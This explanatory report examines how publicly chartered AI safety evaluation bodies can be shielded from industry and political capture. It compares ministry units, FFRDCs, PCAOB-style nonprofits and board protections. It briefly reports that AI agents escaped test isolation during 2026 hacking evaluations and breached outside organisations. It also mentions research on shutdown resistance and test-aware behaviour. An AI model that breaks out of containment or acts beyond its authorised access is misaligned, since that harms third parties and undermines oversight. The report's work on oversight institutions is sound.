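# Publicly chartered bodies for AI safety research and how to keep them independent

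## What these bodies are and what capture means

Governments give some public tasks to organisations partly outside government. A publicly chartered body is an organisation whose purpose and powers come from a statute, a charter or a long-term government contract, whoever manages it. Such bodies inspect auditors, run weapons laboratories and study air pollution, and a few now test advanced AI systems. A body that tests AI needs money or authority from the state and cooperation from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Either the state or the developers can use this dependence to influence what the body examines and reports.

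Some publicly chartered bodies are hybrids that combine three features. They have a public mandate, a stated purpose that their managers cannot rewrite. People outside the civil service manage them, which can let them pay specialists more than a ministry would and keep those specialists when the government changes. The state also backs them with money or legal authority, such as the power to demand documents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors, has all three features.

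Most of the organisations that test AI, or that people cite as examples for how to test it, do not fully combine a public mandate, public backing and private management. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a public mandate and public money, but it is a unit of the British government, and no statute obliges a company to give it a model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California comes closer. The US Department of Energy sets its mission and pays for it, while an outside company runs the site under a long-term contract. This makes it a hybrid, but a weak one for testing AI, because its backing is only financial and it cannot make a private company hand anything over. A commercial testing firm that a developer hires to probe a model before release has only the private management. The contract sets its task, and its customer is the company under test.

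The kind of work a body does matters as much as its legal form. Safety evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. For example, evaluators might give a model a practice network and record whether it can break in. Safety research is the search for better methods, such as a way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Frontier research aims at more capable models. The same people can do all three on the same computers, and the categories overlap, since a good test of hacking skill also gives a developer a target to train towards. But each kind of work creates a different relationship with developers. An evaluator needs a particular company's model, often before release, and that company has a stake in the result. A safety researcher can often work on older or openly published models and mainly needs computing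 power and time. A public body that took up frontier research would compete with the developers for staff and share their ambitions, which would make it awkward for the body to judge them.

Independence became urgent in 2026 because tests of AI models went wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the news agency Anadolu. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside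 a developer with almost the same access as an employee. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to them. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord whose terms include an external auditor. Whether outside evaluators are independent will still depend on who selects them, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

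### One evaluation, from mandate to consequence

A legislature or minister decides the wording of a public body's mandate. That wording determines which questions the body may study, such as whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A government may have good reasons for such a change, but it still controls the wording.

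Whoever renews a body's budget, whether a parliament, a ministry or a company, can make the body cautious without giving it any instructions, because its managers know when the renewal is due. Those managers decide which risks to study with the money they have, and one year they might put hacking ahead of biological weapons or the manipulation of users. Developers can influence this choice by offering a ready-made test for a risk they already handle well, as can ministers by asking for work on whichever risk is in the news.

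The evaluators then need to test the model. Where no law requires the developer to give them access, it decides which version they see, for how many days, and whether they may switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. During testing, much of the influence over the result shifts to the evaluators, because how hard they work to draw out the model's abilities affects its score. An overstretched team, or a tester who hopes for a job at the developer, can therefore produce a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

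These bodies need someone's consent to publish a report. A developer can invoke trade secrets, and a ministry can hold the report back until a summit or trade negotiation is over. After publication, the developer may delay the product's release or lose a customer, a regulator may impose a condition, or nothing may happen. A government that wants the product on the market can prevent any of these consequences.

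The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, lists finance, leadership, staff behaviour and links to the political cycle as similar entry points for undue influence over regulators. Interference near the start of an evaluation leaves hardly any evidence, because a test that managers never commissioned produces no report that someone might leak.

### What counts as capture

A body is captured when its decisions persistently serve the interests of those it oversees or depends on instead of its public purpose. In the best-known source of the idea, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works "primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that only the state has the power to coerce, and that industries seek to use this power to get subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products and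 official price-fixing. A barrier often serves an industry better than a cash subsidy, because new firms would claim a share of the cash.

Stigler's worked example is the limits on truck size and weight that every US state had by the early 1930s. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from truckers. The limits followed the economic interests involved, more or less as his theory predicts. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with that famous line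 as the main example.

The more serious trouble lies in the inference from effects to purposes. Stigler held that scholars should deduce the real aim of a regulation from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply with a remark by the economist Roger Noll: any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. They define capture more narrowly, as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic must do three things:

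- state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few famous cases of capture meet the full standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had by Stigler's account admitted no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and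 Moss think it probably comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's intent and action incomplete.

If an AI testing body's reports on one developer grew milder over three years, a critic alleging capture would need a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking that standard from the statutes a legislature has passed, and a charter that states the body's purpose would provide one. The critic would then have to rule out the possibility that the models had become safer, and show that the developer helped cause the change. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test is strict enough to miss real cases. They accept this because they think people allege capture far too easily, often as a step towards abolishing the regulator.

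Abolition makes sense only under what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave the public better off than it would be without any. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and it is the more likely problem for a testing body, whose reports might be useful but a little too lenient. They also separate Stigler's kind of capture, in which incumbents obtain rules that keep rivals out, from corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI testing regime could suffer the first kind if only the largest developers could afford its tests, and the second if every model passed them.

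### Industry, government and shared outlook

Although capture is usually blamed on industry, politicians can also capture a body that depends on public money. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* lists governments and politicians, alongside companies, among those with strong incentives to capture a regulator. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Institute's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* describes political capture as a key current threat to utility regulators. The version of that essay published by Policy Exchange, a London think tank, says that independence from politicians was a main reason for creating these regulators, and that industry lobbies politicians too. The two kinds of capture can therefore occur together, as when an AI developer that fails to persuade the evaluators complains to the minister.

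Political capture is harder to define than industrial capture because an elected government, unlike a company, has a right to steer public bodies. The OECD warns that independence must not come at the expense of accountability. Carpenter and Moss partly address this difficulty by remarking that deregulation by electorally sanctioned means is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts by itself. By that reasoning, a parliament that openly amends a testing body's charter is exercising its right to steer the body, while an official who telephones to have a finding softened, without any change to the charter, is diverting the body from its purpose. Much conduct falls between these cases, such as a budget cut with no stated motive.

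A third route, cultural capture, requires no bribes or direct pressure. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) examines why American bank regulators spent the two decades before 2007 adopting policies that the banks wanted. In one of his cases, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of national banks, proposed two rules in 2003 that would free those banks from more state law. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules. The agency made some changes but kept the core of the rules. Kwak does not think this can simply be called capture, because a reasonable official could have believed that uniform rules would make credit cheaper.

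He proposes instead that regulators came to believe it partly for reasons unrelated to the argument. According to ProMarket, he says regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social circle. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the companies they regulate and marginalise other viewpoints. The review also offers 33 behavioural indicators for studying it, which suggests that the field had few settled methods.

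Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes and data on friendships and school runs are hard to come by. Carpenter and Moss still count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it. That standard seems right for an accusation but too strict for designing an institution, because a testing body whose staff have absorbed the developers' view of which risks are realistic will miss other risks whether or not anybody planned it. Someone drafting a charter can guard against this drift without having to prove that anyone intended it.

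### Evidence from AI policy

Research on capture in AI is young, and most of it concerns lawmaking rather than testing. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including one with a group. Most participants were Americans in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each participant a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

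Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, from formal lobbying to private dinners, came up in 13, and academic capture, which works through research funding and access to computing power, in 10. Information management, chiefly withholding facts about models and how companies build them, came up in 9. The status of technology executives and engineers, which is the closest of these to Kwak's worry, came up in 7. Many participants thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely hopeless.

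These interview counts measure what informed people believed after seeing a list. They do not establish that agenda-setting changes more decisions than withheld information does, and Wei and colleagues, who did not sample at random, make no such claim. The interviews are more useful as evidence about contacts that leave little public record, because participants had attended the dinners and sat in the congressional offices. Their testimony also runs against Stigler's emphasis. A majority feared rules that were too weak or missing, and only three discussed industry using AI policy to shape competition. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

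Some interviewees spoke directly about evaluation. One complained that companies choose the measures of harm and choose poor proxies, which is interference at the agenda step. Another said that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as the industry and probably absorb some influence there. Wei and colleagues add that the existing market for auditors and model evaluators raises questions about their independence. No participant thought that companies were trying to capture the structure of oversight institutions, but little such structure existed in early 2024.

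In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) relied on news coverage rather than insiders. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and used press reports and earlier literature to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, market influence, elusion of law, influence on knowledge and public debate, and the conflicting involvement of officials, including the revolving door between government and industry. The team then applied the list to 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from a pool the experts had collected and 75 sampled from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

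Two annotators read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35, so the categories need a good deal of interpretation. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on an answer or dropped the label. The final count was 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law, which includes both disregarding existing privacy, copyright, labour and competition law and interpreting it in strained ways. In 49 articles the team also found a justifying narrative, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

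Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' pool but in 3 per cent of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. These gaps reflect how people select and write news more than how companies behave. Reporters cover lawsuits and speeches but seldom witness private meetings, which probably explains why advocacy ranks so high among Wei's interviewees and so low at Reuters. Press coverage will not show how often a developer pressures an evaluator.

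The interviews focus on corporate influence and leave out the role of governments, which Birhane and colleagues include. Their list includes officials who adopt the industry's framing, and they found ten prominent revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. If a body gets its money and mandate from such officials, political and industry pressure on it may be hard to tell apart.

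The studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Wei and colleagues caution against declaring that industry has captured AI policy, while Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The disagreement comes partly from events in the two years between the studies and partly from different definitions of capture. Wei and colleagues use the word only for influence that results in a policy against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues record conduct, such as a company's disregard for a privacy law, whether or not any regulator gave way, and they state that they measure neither the extent of capture nor its causes. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, each of the 249 instances would still need evidence that a policy changed and that the company helped change it.

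## Legal forms and what each one protects

A government can set up its AI evaluators as part of a ministry, as an agency with its own statute, or as a private organisation with a public task. The legal form determines who writes the mandate, who employs the staff, who can change or close the body, and which pay and procurement rules apply. No legal form makes evaluators independent by itself, but the choice affects how many people must agree before a minister can redirect their work and whether anyone outside government would notice the change.

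### A unit inside a ministry

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers set its mandate and can change it, merge the institute with another team or close it without a vote in Parliament. Its staff are civil servants. The institute pays technical specialists allowances on top of normal salaries, within limits set by the government, and buys computing power and outside testing under the same procurement law as the rest of the department.

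CAISI is in much the same position in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. According to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (a Washington policy group), CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year in mid-2025 and worked with developers under voluntary agreements. By then, legislators from both parties had introduced bills in both chambers of Congress to authorise it in statute. Without a statute, the Secretary of Commerce can rename CAISI, as happened in June 2025, or move its staff to other work.

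Critics of this form usually complain about government pay rules. A second Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive total pay of twice the cap that applies to nearly all federal employees, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Some researchers also hold shares in private AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

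A unit inside a ministry can be set up quickly and given classified information, and the minister answers to the legislature for what it does. These advantages matter when testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. However, this legal form was not designed to protect the evaluators from the minister, and it gives them no such protection.

A statute would give CAISI some protection. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to authorise an enlarged CAISI for five years and to designate its director in law as the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the centre after three years. A Secretary of Commerce could not lawfully abolish functions that Congress had required, but would still employ the staff and could tell them which of those functions to do first.

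### A statutory agency at arm's length

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) through an Act of 2022 to fund ambitious research with a high risk of failure. The Act makes ARIA a corporation separate from the Crown. It defines ARIA's functions broadly and lets the agency choose which fields to fund, and the agency has funded work on AI safety among many other fields.

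ARIA employs its own staff, who are not civil servants, and has more latitude over pay than a government department. Parliament also exempted it from the ordinary public procurement rules and left it outside the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have fewer ways to check how it uses these freedoms.

The Act does not give ministers a general power to direct ARIA's research, but they can give it directions in the interests of national security and attach conditions to the grant they pay it. From February 2032, ten years after the Act became law, they can also dissolve ARIA by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve, while dissolving it sooner would require a new Act.

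This statute would protect an AI testing body less than it protects ARIA. Most of ARIA's research has little to do with national security, so the power of direction seldom matters. A testing body would spend much of its time on hacking and biological weapons, and a minister could plausibly claim that nearly any instruction about such work concerned national security. The drafters would have to narrow the exception, perhaps by letting ministers restrict what the body publishes but not what it tests. They would also have to add powers over companies, which ARIA doesn't have or need to fund research.

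### The federally funded laboratory

Lawrence Livermore is a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. The agency that pays for an FFRDC, called the sponsor, writes its mandate into a sponsoring agreement. An outside operator, which can be a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm, employs the staff and sets their pay, although the sponsor must have controls to keep costs reasonable.

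The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs federal purchasing. Its *Part 35* (2026) allows an agency to use a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The FFRDC gets access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, beyond what a normal contractor would see. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms.

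To create an FFRDC, an agency must satisfy ten conditions, which the codified regulation lists in *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*. The list does not prescribe an order, but a department would probably work through it roughly like this:

1. The department verifies that existing sources cannot effectively meet its research need.
2. It states the laboratory's purpose clearly enough to separate the laboratory's work from work that other organisations should do.
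3. It makes sure that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's results.
4. It announces its intention publicly, invites comments, and notifies the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
5. It finds an operator that is either autonomous or an identifiably separate unit of a larger organisation, and that meets the requirements on public interest, conflicts and disclosure.
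6. It sets up cost controls, arranges reasonably continuous support, and rules out quantity manufacturing unless legislation authorises it.
7. The head of the agency approves. At Commerce, the department's own rule, *1335.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, leaves this approval to an official whom its acquisition manual designates.

The department and the laboratory also need a written sponsoring agreement. It must set out the mission, how to end the relationship in an orderly way, what happens to retained earnings, and whether the laboratory may accept work from anyone else. The agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor can then renew it for up to five more.

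The notice requirements are changing. Under the codified rules, as the Federation of American Scientists describes them, a sponsor publishes at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House budget office reviews the plan. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has issued a shorter text in its *FAR Overhaul*. It requires only one notice, still at least 90 days before the contract action, and none when a law mandates the action. Bradley (2025), in *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, told Commerce's contracting officers to follow the new text from 15 January 2026.

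The council now wants to make the rewrite permanent. It proposed a rule covering Part 35 on 18 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) gives 19 October as the deadline for comments and says the council has set no date for a final rule.

A separate proposal could matter more for independence. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a law firm's summary, describes a new section under which every part of the FAR that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the council renewed it. Bradley names two statutes behind the new Part 35, one on when agencies should use procurement contracts and one on the use of FFRDCs, though her list is not exhaustive. Even so, the duty to operate with objectivity and independence appears to rest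 largely on regulation, which the executive can change without Congress. An expired section would stay in the code until a further rulemaking removed it, so the duty would not end immediately.

The defence secretaries, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of NASA must report to Congress and wait 60 days before they can spend Defense Department money on a new FFRDC. This rule does not cover the Secretary of Commerce, who could therefore create an AI laboratory without a specific vote in Congress, provided that Congress had appropriated money the Commerce Department could use. A later secretary could also close the laboratory without a specific vote.

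### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants Commerce to sponsor such a laboratory within two years. Its researchers would develop ways to measure what AI models can do and turn them into standards. They would look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models, such as hidden backdoors or prompts that defeat safeguards. They would also advise on which models and chips need export controls, and support trade negotiations. CAISI would remain in government and oversee the laboratory.

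The proposal describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is about the scale of the one FFRDC that Commerce already sponsors, a cybersecurity centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. The full laboratory would take on every task. The Federation of American Scientists compares it to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a defence FFRDC with roughly 700 staff and about $130 million a year.

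That comparison probably overstates how many AI researchers the money could employ. A budget of $130 million for 700 employees is about $186,000 each, which has to cover computers, offices and travel as well as salaries. The cap on most federal salaries was about $195,000 in 2025, so hiring a new PhD who has an offer of twice the cap would cost nearly $400,000. A laboratory that matched industry pay on this budget would be much smaller than the Software Engineering Institute.

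The memo argues that many researchers will accept less money for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results. It cites researchers who have sought university posts despite drastically lower salaries. This is plausible for some people, but the memo does not estimate how many would come or how large a pay cut they would take.

Computing costs are less of an obstacle. Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but evaluators can work on models that someone else has already trained. The memo's estimate for this work is millions of dollars a year in computing, depending on the size of the effort. However, this approach makes evaluators dependent on developers, as described earlier, because developers own the most advanced trained models.

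According to the memo, recent centres took about 12 to 18 months to set up. The Department of Homeland Security announced its plan for a systems engineering centre in April 2008 and selected MITRE to run it in 2009. Commerce published its first notice for the cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014, about 17 months later. Both periods end when the department chose an operator, and MITRE already ran other federal laboratories. A new operator that still had to recruit AI researchers and obtain computers would likely need longer to start testing.

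The proposal must also show that no existing source can do the job. The memo argues that the Software Engineering Institute serves defence, that Commerce's present FFRDC covers only cybersecurity, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI to speed up other science. It is less convincing about private evaluators, because it mentions nonprofits devoted to AI measurement as possible operators of the laboratory. A sceptical official could ask why Commerce should not give them ordinary contracts instead. The best reply is probably that short contracts would not give them the continuity or the access to government data that an FFRDC has.

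The mandate is a harder problem for independence because the same laboratory would evaluate American models and help promote them abroad. Finding weak safeguards in a leading American model would serve the first task but hurt the second, and the department responsible for trade would sponsor both. According to the memo, the two tasks are compatible because buyers trust well-tested products. That may be true over many years, but in the week before a trade negotiation the department would have an obvious reason to want such a finding withheld. A narrower charter that left export promotion to Commerce's own officials would avoid the conflict with little harm to the research.

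### Known faults of the FFRDC

Critics of FFRDCs complain about micromanagement, mission creep and contracts that agencies renew without seriously weighing alternatives. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges all three complaints in an appendix but argues that the form has worked well overall.

The micromanagement complaint concerns the Department of Energy, which sponsors many of the national laboratories. After criticism of how it managed them, the department adopted closer oversight, which led to worries that the laboratories were losing flexibility. Defenders answer that good sponsors decide what research should achieve and let the laboratory decide how to do it, a view shared by an expert panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses. They also cite NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. After the National Academies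 recommended a mission in 2011 to bring samples back from Mars, NASA decided to launch a new rover, and the laboratory built and operated it.

This answer depends on the sponsor's restraint, which the FAR encourages but does not enforce. That restraint also protects only the laboratory's choice of methods. A sponsor that respects how a laboratory tests models can still decide that the laboratory should not test them for manipulation, and that decision affects the findings more than any dispute over method.

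Mission creep occurs when a laboratory gradually takes on work outside its original purpose. The FAR is meant to prevent this by requiring all work to fall within the laboratory's purpose, mission, general scope of effort or special competency. But work needs to meet only one of these criteria, which weakens the rule considerably. Almost any question about AI falls within an AI laboratory's special competency, so a sponsor could fill the staff's time with procurement advice and export cases until little remained for safety evaluation.

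The rules for renewals already require what critics want. Before each extension, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the laboratory, whether other sources could meet the need, how well the laboratory has performed, and whether it has remained objective and independent. The complaint is therefore about how agencies carry out the reviews. An agency that has relied on a laboratory for years reviews it itself, and the head of the same agency decides whether to renew. Adding outside reviewers, like those the Federation of American Scientists proposes for an enlarged CAISI, would be sensible. They would also help when a sponsor wants to drop a laboratory whose findings it dislikes.

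At each renewal, the sponsor has to determine that the original conditions still hold, including that the government still has officials who can competently judge the laboratory's work. In the proposed design, those officials would be at CAISI. A government that weakened CAISI would also weaken the case for renewing the laboratory, so the two bodies would not be independent safeguards.

### A nonprofit under an agency's supervision

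Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at companies including Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. The Act makes it a nonprofit corporation and states that it is not a government agency. Its staff are not federal employees, and the board may pay them salaries comparable to those in similar private jobs. It does not have to follow federal agencies' procurement rules, and its money comes from compulsory fees.

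The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supervises the board. The SEC appoints its members, approves its annual budget, and must approve its rules before they take effect. It can also relieve the board of responsibility for enforcing particular requirements. Only Congress can abolish the board or remove the inspection duty from the statute.

This form gives an overseer authority over companies, which an FFRDC lacks. An accounting firm must register before it can audit a public company, and a registered firm that refuses to hand over documents risks losing its registration. An AI version could require companies to give testers access to their models as a condition of selling them, and the testers could work for a private employer on private pay scales.

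The drawback of the PCAOB's form is a long chain of approvals. Auditing standards change slowly enough for a supervising commission to approve each rule, but a test for AI models can become useless within months as models improve. A legislature copying the PCAOB would need to let the new body change its tests without prior approval, but still require the supervisor's approval for rules that impose duties on developers. It would also need to choose a supervisor, and no American regulator has the long experience with AI that the SEC had with auditing when the PCAOB was created.

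### A foundation beside the agency

The proposed NIST Foundation would be a nonprofit that Congress authorises to support NIST. It would raise philanthropic and private money, bring outside experts together and run fellowships. One version appeared in a 2024 bill, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, as the Foundation for Standards and Metrology. The Federation of American Scientists compares it to the CDC Foundation, which supports the federal public health agency, and to a newer foundation for energy research.

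In foundations of this type, Congress sets the purpose by law and a separate board manages the organisation. The board employs the staff, who are not federal employees, and can set salaries and make purchases without following agency rules. Congress can change or repeal the authorising law. The head of the parent agency cannot close the foundation, but the foundation has little to do if the agency refuses to work with it.

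A foundation could help CAISI hire a specialist for two years or pay for a workshop that NIST's budget would not cover. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests one as a source of money if Congress underfunds an enlarged CAISI. The memo on the national laboratory accepts that a foundation would not replace the testing body, because it would lack sustained, large-scale technical capacity. A foundation would also shift some of CAISI's dependence from the government to donors, who could include frontier developers unless its charter excluded them.

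### A minister wants a research area dropped

Suppose a testing body studies whether AI models would resist being shut down. A minister thinks the work is speculative and embarrasses an industry the government wants to attract, and would like the staff to study hacking instead. This might be the right decision, so a good legal form would allow it but require the minister to make it openly and give reasons.

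A minister can change the work plan of a unit such as UK AISI or CAISI by instructing its senior officials. The minister doesn't need agreement from anyone outside the department and doesn't have to publish the instruction. If a statute required the research, the minister could stop it only by asking the legislature to amend the statute, or could leave the duty in place and assign almost nobody to the work.

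To influence an agency on ARIA's model, the minister has to persuade the people who run it. If they refuse, the minister can attach a condition to the next grant, claim that national security justifies a direction, or ask Parliament to amend the Act. Each of these takes time, which gives the agency a chance to object.

Changing an FFRDC's basic purpose requires the same steps as creating the center, including a public notice at least 90 days in advance. However, Commerce can stop research on a subject without changing that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists expects the laboratory's contracts with its sponsoring agencies to determine its priorities, so Commerce can stop ordering research on shutdown resistance, for example. The charter would still list the subject, and the public might learn of the change only when reports stopped appearing.

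The FAR offers a partial remedy by allowing several agencies to sponsor one laboratory, provided that one of them takes the lead. A sponsoring agreement may also allow work for outside organisations. If Commerce lost interest, the Department of Energy could pay for the same research, but only if the agreement permitted this from the start, because otherwise Commerce could refuse.

Under the PCAOB's form, the minister's counterpart would be the president or a cabinet secretary, neither of whom can give the board orders about its work. To stop the tests, they would need a majority of the supervising commission to reject the budget or strike out the relevant rule. If the statute required the tests, Congress would have to amend it. Research the board had started on its own initiative would be easier to stop, since a budget cut might be enough.

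A foundation could keep funding outside researchers regardless of the minister's wishes, as long as its charter covered the subject. It could not make NIST's staff continue their work, so the remaining research would lack access to the government's data and to models that developers had shared with CAISI.

| Legal form | Easiest way to drop the area | Who else must agree | What the public would see |
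|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry | Instruct officials | Nobody outside the department | Possibly nothing |
| Arm's-length agency (ARIA's form) | Persuade the agency or attach a condition to its grant | The agency's leaders, unless the minister uses the grant | Perhaps a grant condition; a new Act if the agency resists |
| FFRDC | Stop ordering the research | Nobody outside the sponsoring department | Possibly nothing; a notice if the basic purpose changes |
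| Supervised nonprofit (PCAOB's form) | Have the supervisor cut the budget or change a rule | A majority of the supervising commission; Congress if the statute requires the work | A budget decision, a rule change or a bill |
| Foundation | Stop the agency's own work | The foundation's board, for research it funds elsewhere | Possibly nothing at the agency |

An FFRDC is, by this measure, much closer to a ministry unit than its private management suggests. Its protections for pay, recruitment and technical method are valuable, but the sponsor still controls the research agenda. To strengthen the model, Congress could create the laboratory by statute, name the risks it must study, and require the sponsor to publish any decision to stop work on one of them. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 is a partial precedent, because it authorised the Department of Homeland Security to set up its research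 centres.

A statute that names specific risks can miss ones that emerge later. Legislators in 2020, for example, would probably not have listed AI agents that break out of a test environment. A workable law would probably name a few broad areas, let the body add others, and require a public explanation whenever anyone removes one.

### Whether any AI safety body is a full hybrid

No AI safety body in the United States or Britain is now a full hybrid. Officials run UK AISI and CAISI, and private evaluators such as METR have no public charter. ARIA has all three features of a hybrid, but it is a general science funder. The National AI Laboratory would qualify if Commerce created it, but only if it had funding and no authority over developers.

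The European Union's AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, one of its own departments, so no outside organization manages the work.

Two Asian institutes come closer to a full hybrid. South Korea placed its AI Safety Institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research organisation, and Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. Both have a government assignment, public money and managers who work outside a ministry. Their backing is only financial, like that of an American FFRDC.

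## Boards, removal and pressure from government

A government that can't easily change a body's charter can often replace the people who run it. Leaders who could lose their jobs over an unwelcome report may soften it before anyone asks them to. Legislatures can reduce this pressure in several ways, but all of them have gaps.

### How the law can protect leaders

Nomination rules that divide the power to appoint make it harder for a government to fill a board with allies. In the United States, the president nominates the heads of most major agencies and the Senate confirms them. Elsewhere, a minister may have to choose from a shortlist that someone else drew up. But a minister can still leave seats empty or install an acting chair who hopes to get the permanent job.

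Fixed terms let members serve past the next election. Staggered terms end in different years, so no government can replace the whole board at once. On a board with five members and five-year terms, one seat opens each year, and a new government would need about three years to appoint a majority. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single long, non-renewable term removes that incentive.

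A fixed term does not protect a body's leader if the government can end it early at will. A for-cause rule allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Publishing a finding the government dislikes should not count as one of them. The government can still get around the rule by alleging misconduct, cutting the leader's pay or moving the work to another office.

While these rules restrain governments, a legislature can also restrain industry by barring some people from the board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows exactly two of the PCAOB's five members to be certified public accountants, and if one of them is the chair, that person must not have practiced in the previous five years. A similar rule for an AI safety body might bar anyone who recently worked for a frontier developer or still holds shares in one. The board would lose some expertise, and the rule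 would not exclude a consultant who shares the developers' outlook or a member who hopes to work for one later.

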